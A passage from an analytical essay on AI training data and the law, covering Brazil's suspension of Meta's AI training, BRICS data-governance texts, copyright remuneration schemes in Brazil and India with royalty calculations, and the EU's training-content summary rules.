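1. Legitimate interest did not cover the training. Posts and pictures can reveal someone's politics, religion or sexuality, which makes them sensitive data. Even without that problem, people who had shared things with family and friends, often years earlier, could not have expected Meta to build an AI model from them.
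2. Meta had not explained the change clearly, and had told Brazilians less than Europeans.
3. Users could not easily object. Lima and Augustini list the eight steps a Brazilian had to take on Instagram, ending with a form on which she had to justify her refusal. Europeans could reach their form in three clicks.
4. Meta had not shown how the training served the best interests of children and teenagers, as the LGPD requires, or what it would do to protect them.

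The order covered all of Meta's products and extended to people who had never joined any of them, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024). Meta had five working days to show that it had taken AI training out of its policy, and a responsible officer had to sign a declaration that the processing had stopped. The fine for failing to comply was 50,000 reais a day, which the Associated Press (2024) converted to $8,820. Meta's revenue that year averaged roughly $450 million a day, so the suspension was a much heavier sanction than the fine.

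Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the order for protecting children and respecting people's expectations when they posted, in some cases decades before these systems existed. It also noted that Meta had been training on its American users' public posts since the previous year. Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro told the Associated Press that the authority had punished the one big technology company that announced its plans in advance, and that others would "very likely" respond by disclosing less. He has a point, because a regulator struggles to suspend an undisclosed practice. But the authority's complaint was partly that Meta had not properly informed Brazilians, and companies could easily satisfy a rule that only required them to publish a policy.

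Meta asked the authority to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused, because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, although it allowed the company five more working days to certify that the training had stopped. On 30 August it accepted a fuller plan and lifted the suspension. Meta had agreed to:

- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began;
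- give users and non-users an easier form for objecting, with fewer clicks;
- explain the training more clearly in its privacy policy and on its websites;
- replace identifying details with codes during the first stage of training, and guard against attempts to work out who people were;
- leave out the data of anyone under 18.

The notices started going out on 3 September, as Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported.

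Digital Policy Alert describes the last condition as a commitment not to use data from minors' accounts, which would not cover pictures of children that parents post on their own accounts. Lima and Augustini had raised this habit as a particular risk in Brazil. The August decision did not explain how Meta would find such pictures. It also did not settle whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before July and, if so, what should happen to that data.

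The authority also left the main legal question, whether legitimate interest can justify AI training, to an inspection that continued after the suspension ended. It does not appear to have published a final answer. In practice, adults got an opt-out rule much like the European one for copyright, with better notice than before, but nobody received payment.

### What regulators have done since

Brazil has strengthened its data protection authority, ANPD. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) records that the government turned it into a full regulatory agency in September 2025, that a law confirmed the change in February 2026, and that the reform created 200 posts for data protection specialists. In a planning note, ANPD (2025) proposed AI as one of four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027.

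In August 2026 Brazil's data protection agency announced its largest recent penalty, a fine of 153.7 million reais for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, for handling children's data without a valid legal basis (ANPD 2026). The case did not concern AI training. The amount equals more than eight years of the daily fine Meta had faced. The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data, and the company could appeal. ByteDance agreed to practise data minimisation by collecting much less from people who watch without an account. It will collect only their language and region, basic device details to prevent fraud, and data for improving the app's performance.

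Governments, like companies, can fail to meet data protection requirements. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reports that the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, found that facial recognition in public schools in the state of Paraná lacked an adequate legal basis. The state education department had also obstructed the agency's inspectors.

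India's competition authority acted before any data protection regulator could. In November 2024 it fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) over a 2021 WhatsApp policy that made users accept wider data sharing or leave the service. It treated the policy as an unfair condition that a dominant company had imposed. This objection to the bargain itself is closer to the everyday meaning of "exploitative" than anything in data protection law.

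### The data colonialism argument

Critics apply a similar idea to whole countries under the name "data colonialism", a term that the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised in 2019. In the form that best fits the BRICS texts, the argument runs like this:

1. People in a developing country produce posts, pictures, searches and other data that AI companies find valuable.
2. Foreign companies take the data on terms that they write themselves and that users cannot bargain over, and pay no money for it.
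3. The profits, the skilled jobs and the control over the finished models end up mostly abroad.
4. The country then pays to use those models and comes to depend on them.
5. Such an exchange is unfair, much as it was unfair when colonies exported cotton cheaply and bought back the cloth.
6. The country is therefore entitled to a share of the gains, or to limit what leaves.

The test for exploitation is what each side gets and whether people had a real chance to refuse. A company could pass both privacy tests and still fail this one, for instance by training on properly anonymised Brazilian data and keeping all the profit in California.

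Copying data from the open web generally leaves it available to others, whereas a colony that shipped its cotton no longer had it. A Brazilian start-up could train on the same photographs as a foreign company, but it lacks computing power and money, and blocking foreign crawlers would provide neither. The comparison with colonial extraction is stronger for data inside a platform. Meta holds the full archive of Brazilian Facebook posts and decides who else may have it, so in practice the start-up cannot reuse the posts.

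Another objection is that local people already get something back. Tens of millions of Brazilians use Facebook without paying, so it is misleading to say that Meta takes their data for nothing. Defenders of the argument reply that both sides can gain from an unfair bargain. A farmer who borrows at a ruinous rate to save his harvest is better off than he would be without the loan, but most people would still say that the lender exploited him. The reply works, but it depends on what a fair division would be, and the argument doesn't specify one. The case is simpler for people who never joined Facebook, since Meta could use data about them without providing them any service in return.

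The Meta case supports the argument with some evidence of unequal terms. Meta gave Europeans notice and a three-click form, but gave Brazilians neither. It corrected this under pressure from a national regulator, without any transfer of money or technology.

The last step of the argument is the weakest because it treats a country as a single party with a single claim. If Brazil's government collected a share of the gains, the people who wrote the posts might never receive any of it. The company taking the data may also come from a BRICS country, as ByteDance does, and the Paraná schools show that a government can take its own people's data on bad terms.

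Even so, this is probably the best reading of the leaders' phrase. They list "violation of privacy" separately, right after "exploitative data extraction", so the two probably mean different things. "Exploitative" also suits a complaint about unfair returns better than one about missing paperwork. BRICS governments had asked for a share of the returns a few weeks earlier.

### The Data Economy Governance Understanding

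On 21 May 2025, the BRICS trade ministers, meeting in Brasília, approved the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, which BRICS (2025) published as an annex to their joint declaration. The ministers do not mention AI in it, but they propose a global framework on data that would aim to give developing countries and the people living in them a share of its "monetary and non-monetary benefits". Their proposal matches the conclusion of the data colonialism argument, but they put it in diplomatic language and do not accuse anyone.

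They also admit that governments lack statistics on data flows and ask national statistical offices to work on methods for estimating what data is worth. Without such estimates, nobody can calculate a country's share.

The ministers write that each BRICS nation "retains the sovereign right to own and regulate data". Governments ordinarily regulate data, but owning it is a much larger claim, and the ministers do not specify whose data they mean. They give less attention to individuals. They list the protection of privacy among their objectives, but the item on personal data protection contains only an instruction to adopt policies that ensure people's rights.

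Several passages in the ministers' text accommodate governments that want opposite things. The ministers accept data localisation (rules that keep data on servers inside the country) and in the same sentence hope for "seamless digital trade". On copyright, they promise only to exchange experiences, and in a way that does not endanger "the expansion of the national data economy". The leaders' later insistence that protection "must be in place" did not come from this text.

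Brazil had hoped the text would go further. A plan that BRICS published while the text was being prepared included a study of a common regional data market, in which platforms and industries in the member countries would exchange data. The ministers kept data markets and data exchanges as business models worth supporting, but dropped the common market. They agreed to hold an annual session on the data economy and to let each country that chairs BRICS set up temporary task forces. Companies that move personal data between members would need something more practical, such as the model contract clauses annexed to *Fostering Sustainable Data Flows in the BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2025).

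The leaders based the data governance paragraph of the Rio AI statement on this text. They cite "our commitments" under the Understanding and call for developing countries to have "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure access to quality data". They want governments to provide this access while respecting laws on privacy, personal data, algorithmic transparency, intellectual property and national security. Here the leaders mainly want more data to reach developing countries, while in the copyright clause, two paragraphs later, they want to stop data from being taken. These demands are much easier to reconcile if the complaint is about who benefits from the data rather than how much of it companies collect.

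### Why copyright is a poor tool for privacy

Whichever meaning the leaders intended, they chose copyright as the remedy. The owner of a work and the person it describes are often different people, as with the nurse and her newspaper and in the four examples that follow.

A woman who takes a selfie normally owns the copyright in it, and the picture is also her personal data. The leaders' remedy works best in this case, though she has probably licensed the picture to the platform where she posted it. If a friend had taken the picture of her, the friend would own the copyright.

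Copyright does not protect a person if an AI system makes a new picture of her without closely copying an existing one, but data protection law can still apply. In January 2026 Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) examined Grok, the chatbot on X, after users had it turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. In a technical note, ANPD (2026) reasoned that an artificial image of an identifiable person is itself personal data, and that someone who posts a photograph has not agreed to any later use of it by doing so. The agency added that Grok's design also endangered people who do not use X. In February the agency and two other Brazilian authorities found that X had not provided enough evidence that its fixes worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*.

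If a newspaper's front page shows a man crossing the road, the picture belongs to the photographer or the newspaper, not to him. The LGPD exempts purely journalistic uses, so a Brazilian paper can print the picture without asking him. A developer that trains on the paper's archive is not doing journalism, so he could invoke the LGPD against it. Under the copyright clause, however, the newspaper would give permission and receive any payment.

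The diagnosis and blood pressure readings in a medical record are facts, which copyright does not protect. A doctor's longer notes may be protected, but then the doctor or the hospital owns the rights. If the hospital sold its files to an AI company, the use would be authorised under copyright law, and the patient would have to rely on the LGPD's strict rules for health data. Much of the most private information about people, such as locations, test results, purchases and contact lists, also has no author.

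People in a village have told a folk tale for centuries. No living author owns it, and it describes no identifiable person, so a developer may normally copy it without infringing copyright or data protection law, except where a country has a special law on folklore. If a folklorist published her own version last year, she owns the copyright in her wording. She could sell a licence to an AI company, and the villagers who told her the story would have no right to any of the money.

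### Misappropriated knowledge and heritage

The villagers' complaint resembles the argument about countries, applied to a community, and fits neither of the privacy readings of "exploitative data extraction". The leaders address it separately from the copyright clause, in a paragraph headed "AI Must be Inclusive", where they recognise a risk that AI developers and users will misappropriate and misrepresent knowledge, heritage and cultural values.

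Misappropriation occurs when outsiders take a tale and profit from it. Misrepresentation occurs when a model generates an inaccurate version, perhaps mixing the tale with a better-known story from elsewhere. The BRICS leaders connect both risks to heritage that is "insufficiently represented in datasets and AI models", and most of their remedies address that shortage. They point to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and call for respect for linguistic and cultural diversity, cooperation on broad multilingual datasets, and training for local AI specialists.

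Better datasets may well correct misrepresentation. A model trained on forty versions of a tale in the original language should tell it better than one trained on a single English summary. But for a community that regards the tale as sacred, or simply as its own, collecting those versions is itself misappropriation. The BRICS leaders do not mention asking such a community for consent or paying it.

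## Fair remuneration and the schemes proposed for it

The BRICS leaders want room for "fair remuneration mechanisms", but they give no reason in the copyright clause why AI developers should pay anybody. The usual argument for payment has three premises:

1. AI models gain value from the works in their training data.
2. The people who made those works lose income because of the models, or deserve a share of what the models earn.
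3. Developers can pay at a cost they can bear.

The argument for fair remuneration depends on three claims: developers gain from using creators' work, they do so at creators' expense, and payment can be collected for less than it brings in. If developers gain at nobody's expense, they may owe nothing. If payment costs more to collect than it brings in, a novelist benefits little from being owed it.

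### What works add to a model

Taken together, the works are worth a great deal, since a language model trained on no text could not write a sentence. Developers already pay for some of them. The Copyright Alliance reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026), a submission to the Indian government, that it tracked more than 200 licences for AI development in two years, including deals between the New York Times and Amazon and between Getty Images and the search company Perplexity.

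The value of a single work is much harder to see. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta argued that one book changed its model's results on standard tests by less than 0.06%, a difference it likened to noise. If so, Meta could drop any one novel without making the model worse, and the fair price of that novel would seem to be zero.

But the same reasoning applies to every book, so it would also imply that the whole library is worth nothing. Meta's figure does suggest that nobody can work out a payment by measuring each book's effect on the model. Most schemes instead set a total first and then divide it.

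Developers also dispute which part of a work they use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for large technology companies, argues in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026) that training extracts patterns and facts, which nobody can own under copyright. A fee for training would therefore, in its view, make developers pay for information that anyone may read. Right holders can reply that a developer has to copy the expression to get at the patterns, and that companies would not buy well-edited archives if any text would do. CCIA answers that companies buying archives are mostly paying for access to material that is not on the open web, so the price is a poor measure of what training itself is worth. That answer is fair for newspapers' back files but weaker for books and recordings, which a developer can buy in a shop.

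### Who loses, and who deserves a share

The most careful evidence for claims of lost income comes from freelance work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They compared people in writing jobs with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less, before and after its release in November 2022. Relative to the others, the writers' monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%, and a good record with past clients did not protect them.

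The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, because a general slump in freelancing would have hit both groups. But the study covers only one website over a few months, and the models have improved greatly since then, so the effect today could be much larger. It also covers only commissioned writing, so it can't be used to judge what has happened to royalties from novels or songs.

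Evidence that generative AI reduces creators' income comes mostly from surveys and forecasts. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, 39% said that it had already reduced their income, but the most worried novelists may have been more likely to respond, and few authors can know why a book sold badly. A widely quoted forecast that AI will put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028 comes from a consultancy hired by the world's collecting societies, such as GEMA, and depends on assumptions about how much people will listen to AI music instead of human-made music.

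Even perfect evidence of loss would not show whom developers should pay, because the people who lose income to a model may not be the people whose work trained it. A copywriter loses a client because a model can write copy, whether or not her own sentences were in the training data, while a dead poet whose collected works were in it loses nothing.

Economists tend to ask instead whether people will keep creating new works. According to a study for the European Parliament (2025), copyright exists to encourage new works, not to insure the income from old ones. The study reports that creators produce less once they learn that AI developers are training on their work. Christian Peukert and colleagues found this on Unsplash, a site for free photographs, which released 25,000 pictures as an AI dataset in 2020. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left the site more often than the others,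 and those who stayed uploaded much less. These photographers were giving their pictures away, so they cannot have been reacting to a lost fee, and they may have kept taking photographs and posted them elsewhere. If the finding does generalise, it supports paying for new works but offers little support for paying retroactively for existing ones.

The claim to a share of the gains doesn't depend on having suffered a loss. Someone who supplies a material for a profitable product is normally paid for it, even if she had no other use for it. One objection is that people learn from books without giving the author part of their salary. Agrawal (2026) makes a legal version of this objection in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, arguing that the designers of an Indian plan for compulsory royalties set a remedy without first establishing that anyone had committed a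 wrong.

One reply is to admit that existing law may give no such right and propose a new one. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, an American law review essay, proposes an exclusive right to license AI training, a "learnright", on the ground that machines take in vast amounts of material far faster and more cheaply than people can. I think most readers would grant that the scale is different. The real disagreement is over whether scale alone creates a duty to pay, and no study of incomes will settle that.

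### What payment would cost

A developer that used ten million works and spent $50 of staff time on each negotiation would spend $500 million before paying any author. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court accepted a similar argument when it refused to stop OpenAI from using the articles of ANI, an Indian news agency. Justice Amit Bansal thought it "economically unviable" to build a language model if that required licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

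Supporters of payment answer that nobody has to negotiate ten million times. A developer could deal with one body, much as a radio station plays songs by thousands of writers under a handful of licences. The judge's worry about many sources does not apply to a scheme with a single source, although the size of the fee could still be a problem. The Copyright Alliance adds that small AI companies such as Bria, Moonvalley and KLAY have managed to license what they need. Most of its examples make pictures, video or music, for which a few large catalogues can supply much of the material. A general language model draws on millions of websites whose owners belong to no catalogue.

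Developers also resist fees because of competition with China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones could not.

### The United States government's position

President Donald Trump took the same position when he presented his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seventeen days after the Rio summit. The plan contains no policy on copyright, but Trump discussed it in his speech. He said that a country could not have a successful AI programme if it had to pay for every article and book, called the idea "not doable", and added that China was not doing it. He compared training to a person reading and learning, but accepted that AI should not plagiarise.

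In a draft report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought fair use was least likely to protect developers who used large numbers of works, especially from pirate sources, to make things that compete with the originals. But it advised the government to let the licensing market develop rather than impose a compulsory scheme. The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out.

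In a fuller statement to Congress in March 2026, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful but wants the courts to decide. It suggested that Congress let right holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, provided that Congress does not specify when a licence is required. The administration therefore opposes a duty to pay but does not object to payments that companies agree to make.

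A BRICS member that made fees compulsory would collect much of the money from American companies, whose government thinks they owe nothing. CCIA calls India's proposed royalty a disguised digital services tax that falls mainly on American firms. That comparison could expose India to tariffs, because Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose them on countries with digital taxes.

### Five ways to pay

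In an individual deal, a developer and a right holder sign a contract on whatever terms they agree, including what the developer may do with the works and for how long. Such deals suit a record company or a newspaper with a large archive, but a developer is unlikely to contact a blogger.

Collective licensing extends the market to smaller right holders. They authorise a collecting society to license their works as a group, and it negotiates with developers. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, and bodies in the United States and Britain have introduced or announced their own licences. One of them, the Copyright Clearance Center, has an interest in promoting the idea. Its *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI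 Future* (2026) presents collective licences as a complement to direct deals that gives everyone more certainty while the courts are still deciding. Wolters Kluwer notes that such licences for training remain rare in the EU. A voluntary society can license only the works of people who have joined. Some countries therefore allow extended collective licensing, under which the licence also covers non-members unless they object.

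A remuneration right is a right to be paid for a use that the right holder cannot forbid. In many countries, for example, performers and record companies can't stop radio stations from playing their recordings, but the stations must pay them.

A statutory licence has much the same result for the user. The law gives everyone permission in return for a set fee, so users do not negotiate with rights holders. India already has such a licence for broadcasting music.

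A levy is a charge on a product or company that need not be tied to the use of any particular work. Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965 because people were taping music at home and nobody could track what they taped. A government could similarly charge AI companies and give the money to creators, including those whose works no developer had used.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who may refuse | Who shares out the money |
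|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deal | The developer and the right holder | Either of them | The right holder, under its contracts with authors |
| Collective licensing | The collecting society and the developer, sometimes with a tribunal for disputes | The society or the developer; right holders can stay out | The collecting society |
| Remuneration right | Usually a collecting society and users, with a court or tribunal for disputes | No right holder; a developer can avoid paying by not using the works | Usually a collecting society |
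| Statutory licence | The law or an official body | No right holder; a developer can avoid paying by not using the works | The body that the law names |
| Levy | The government | Nobody who sells the product or service | Collecting societies or a public fund |

Actual proposals mix these schemes. Brazil's bill combines a duty to pay with individual and collective bargaining, while an Indian committee proposes a statutory licence whose price works rather like a levy.

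### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, in December 2024. Its copyright chapter first requires a public summary of the protected content used in development, then sets out who may use works and who must pay.

Under article 63, research bodies, schools, museums, public archives and libraries may mine protected works to develop AI without permission or payment. They must have lawful access, have no commercial purpose, copy no more than they need and not compete with the normal sale of the works. A university lab controlled by a commercial AI company does not qualify.

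Article 64 lets right holders forbid all other uses of their works in AI development. If a right holder objects only after the training, the developer may still have to pay damages for that use. The senators did not clarify whether silence counts as permission, so lawyers could read the article as an opt-out rule or as a restatement of the ordinary need for consent.

Article 65 requires anyone who uses protected content in mining, training or developing an AI system to pay the right holders, who can negotiate alone or through a collecting society. The amount must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the developer's size and how far the system's output may compete with the originals. No official sets a rate, so the hardest part, agreeing on the amount, is left to negotiation. A small publisher facing a company like Google would have a right to payment but no set amount.

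The chapter limits payment to right holders who live in Brazil or come from countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. Hardly any country has such a rule, so most foreign authors would get nothing. The senators may have wanted to keep the money in Brazil or to encourage other governments to adopt similar rules, but the condition is hard to reconcile with the Berne Convention's rule of equal treatment for foreign authors.

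A separate article requires AI systems that use people's images or voices to respect their personality rights. This helps people who appear in photographs, because copyright generally does not protect them.

The bill is not yet law. The president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. In August an advisory council of Congress debated whether developers should pay journalists and others (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). The speakers wanted a law that protects journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais,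 aponta debate*, 2026), but that aim does not settle how to draft it. On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the duty to pay as something the bill would introduce. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate.

### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) appointed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. The committee published its proposal, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), that December. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for AI training.

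Most technology companies wanted a free exception for text and data mining, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected both. It rejected the exception because it would leave creators unable to claim anything. It also rejected an opt-out, because small creators may not know about it and can't check whether developers respect it. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) explains the case against voluntary licences, which is that individual deals would be impossible at this scale and would shut out start-ups, while collecting societies could hold out for excessive fees.

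The committee proposed a scheme that would work as follows:

1. Developers may train on any work they have accessed lawfully, and right holders cannot withhold their works.
2. Once a developer earns money from its system, it pays a percentage of that system's worldwide gross revenue every year. The committee left the percentage open. A panel that the government appoints would set it and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court.
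3. The money goes to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of work, such as music or film.
4. The collective divides the money between the classes according to what each developer reports having used.
5. Each society pays the owners who have registered their works, whether or not they are members. It may divide the money equally or by value.
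6. If a class of work has no society, the collective keeps its share for up to three years and then moves it to a welfare fund for creators in that field.

The scheme would also apply to models already trained. In a dispute over non-payment, a developer that denied using someone's work would have to prove that it had not used it.

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented as a member of the committee. It wanted a mining exception for commercial and non-commercial uses, with a machine-readable opt-out for open websites and contract terms for everything else. In *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025), an unnamed large technology company told The Hindu that the burden of proof was impossible to meet, because a model may produce something similar to a text by chance and the company would have to show that the text had never been in its data.

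CCIA objects most to the use of worldwide revenue. An Indian royalty on sales in Canada has no clear connection with Indian works, and if fifty countries did the same, the percentages would add up. Developers might respond by leaving out Indian material, so that their models would cover India less well. This threat is less convincing than the objection about adding up percentages, since a company that wants Indian customers needs a model that works in Indian languages. But developers may find it easier to avoid the royalty by training abroad. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* points out that a company that did so, beyond the reach of Indian copyright law, could sell to Indians and owe nothing, while an Indian start-up that trained at home would pay from its first rupee of revenue because the committee set no minimum.

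Right holders have different complaints. The Copyright Alliance objects above all to losing the right to refuse, and expects a compulsory fee to value every work alike and undercut the deals its members are now signing. It also argues that the plan fails the three-step test in the Berne Convention, because a licence for all works and all AI companies is no "special case" and conflicts with a normal way of earning money from a work. The committee could answer that its plan offers payment, which a free exception does not. Payment is relevant to whether an author suffers unreasonable harm, but less relevant to the first step, which concerns how broad the rule is.

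The Cyril Shroff Centre also points out that the committee wants to license past training but require lawful access only for future training. A developer that trained on pirated books years ago might therefore clear its record by paying the ordinary royalty.

The money may also not reach the owners. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, predicts in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) that checking owners' identities and bank details will be practically impossible, and doubts that one official body can find the right price. CCIA warns that people will register large numbers of worthless works to collect royalties. It has an interest in saying so, but royalties would create that incentive.

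The Delhi ruling has made it harder to win support for the plan. Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law for private use and research. The committee had offered developers legal protection in exchange for a royalty, and they have less reason to accept if they already have that protection. Parliament could still impose the royalty, but it would be charging for a use that courts may allow for free.

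India has no bill and no royalty rate so far. The government extended its deadline for comments to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). An official had said in December that the law would change within three years and that a second paper, on works made by AI, would follow in about two months. In October 2026 the committee had fallen silent and the second paper did not exist, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

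### What a royalty might come to

In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $10 billion a year from its models and owes a 1% royalty, or $100 million. A collecting body divides the money equally among 10 million registered works, so each work earns $10 a year before the body deducts its costs.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which covered about 482,000 books. That is roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees, or more than three hundred years of the hypothetical royalty.

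The royalty is a fee for lawful use, whereas Anthropic was settling claims over its pirated copies, since the judge had accepted the training itself as fair use. The settlement gave it no licence for future training. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, with no proof of loss. For this many books, that meant about $360 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle.

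The settlement also covered few works, because many of the seven million pirated copies were duplicates or lacked the timely registration with the US Copyright Office that the settlement required. The same money spread over all seven million would have come to about $214 a copy.

Changing the royalty rate and the number of works gives these yearly payments for each work, with revenue still at $10 billion:

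| Royalty rate | 1 million works | 10 million works | 100 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 5% | $500 | $50 | $5 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

The rate and the number of works matter equally in the formula, but the number of works can vary far more. A government could perhaps raise the rate from 1% to 10%. If it counted every blog post and holiday photograph, the number of works could go from ten million to billions, and each would earn a few cents. Even if the developer paid out all its revenue, ten million works would get only $1,000 each. To pay $3,000 a work at a rate of 1%, the scheme could cover only about 33,000 works.

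The Cyril Shroff Centre reached the same conclusion about India without giving figures: an equal division would leave each registrant with too little to encourage anyone to create. But in the original example, a newspaper with 200,000 registered articles would collect $2 million a year, while a poet with one book would get $10. If somebody registered another ten million machine-written stories, everyone else's payment would halve. India's committee left the question of whether such stories have copyright for its missing second paper.

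Some licensing deals have offered higher prices for lawful use. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors of some non-fiction books a deal to license their work for three years to a technology company, which reporters identified as Microsoft. The price was $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. The buyer wanted those particular books and could ignore the rest, whereas a universal scheme has to cover every work.

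### What would make a payment fair

If "fair" means the market price, a novelist in Kerala whose only book was used by a developer in training should get whatever a willing buyer would pay, perhaps $2,500 and perhaps nothing. The Copyright Alliance prefers this standard, which respects her right to refuse but only works where the law gives her that right. Under India's plan there would be no market price, and if the training is fair dealing, the price of anything on the open web is close to zero.

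If "fair" means compensation for loss, the developer should pay the novelist for the sales she lost because of its model. That could be far more than $2,500 if the model has driven readers away from novels like hers, but nothing if her readers are loyal, however much the developer learned from her book. An illustrator who lost work to a model might have a better claim, even if no developer ever copied her pictures. A levy could meet this standard if somebody could measure the losses, but existing studies are far from doing that for individuals.

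Under the third standard, a share of the gains, her payment rises and falls with the developer's revenue, regardless of what has happened to her own. India's percentage follows this standard, as does the BRICS trade ministers' wish to distribute the benefits of data. It is the easiest standard to administer, and in her case it might yield $10. She may well find this insulting, and it would still be a real cost to a start-up that has never made a profit.

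The BRICS culture ministers asked for creators to be "fairly" paid, but neither they nor the leaders chose among these standards. Brazil's senators mixed them in article 65. Free negotiation corresponds to the market price, the effect of competing output to compensation, and the developer's size loosely to a share of the gains. A court applying the article to the novelist's book could therefore reach almost any figure.

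## Transparency about what goes into and comes out of a model

The novelist in Kerala can hardly claim fair payment, however a government defines it, unless she can find out that a developer used her book. Without that information, she also cannot check whether a developer has respected her opt-out. In the sentence after the copyright clause, the BRICS leaders ask for "transparency over AI model inputs and outputs". They do not specify how much a developer should disclose or to whom, although the claims a right holder can bring depend on both.

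### Four degrees of disclosure

| Disclosure | What the novelist can learn | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| General description | The model learned from books, among other things | A levy, or a royalty that all registered authors share equally |
| List of sources | The developer used a certain dataset or website | An objection, negotiation or lawsuit by the owner of that source; a claim of her own only if she can look inside it |
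| Searchable record of works | Her novel is in the training data | Payment or damages for that novel |
| Access for an auditor | Nothing, unless the auditor reports to her | Proof of where the developer got its copy, and of whether its published records are complete |

In 2023 the American magazine The Atlantic, rather than an AI developer, put a search tool online for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used for training. The tool let any author quickly check whether the collection contained their work.

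Even a complete record of titles would not show whether the use was unauthorised. In the EU, for instance, that also depends on lawful access and opt-outs, which an auditor could check by looking at the files and the dates. The New York Times got to inspect OpenAI's training data by suing the company, which set up computers where the newspaper's lawyers could search the data. Few novelists could afford such a search, but a regulator could do one for all of them.

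### The European Union's training summary

The EU has the most developed disclosure rule in force. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content on a standard form, even if it gives the model away. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for:

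- the total amount of text, pictures, sound and video, each within one of three ranges;
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the developer used;
- for websites that the developer crawled, the names of its crawlers, the dates, the types of site and a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken (small companies list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer);
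- whether the developer used licensed works, its own users' data or the output of other AI models;
- what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The ranges on the EU's form are very wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces into which software splits text), so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used almost 10,000 times as much text as the other. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed a stricter form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the EU replaced precise figures with approximate ones.

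Developers do not have to list individual works on the form. The European Commission reasoned that the law requires only a summary, and that more detail would endanger trade secrets. Developers need not name the publishers that have licensed works to them, and they name other private datasets only if it is already publicly known that they used them. If a developer bought the Kerala novel and scanned it, the author might learn from the form only that the company had digitised some books.

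A newspaper with a large online archive has a good chance of finding its domain name on the list, but a poet with ten poems on her own website probably won't, even if the crawler copied all ten. The Commission recommends that developers tell such people, on request, whether they used a particular site, but developers can refuse. The mandatory parts of the form also leave out pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, as Gemini may have done in the Hungarian case.

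### How developers have filled in the form

At first the largest developers ignored the form. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with very brief descriptions of their data.

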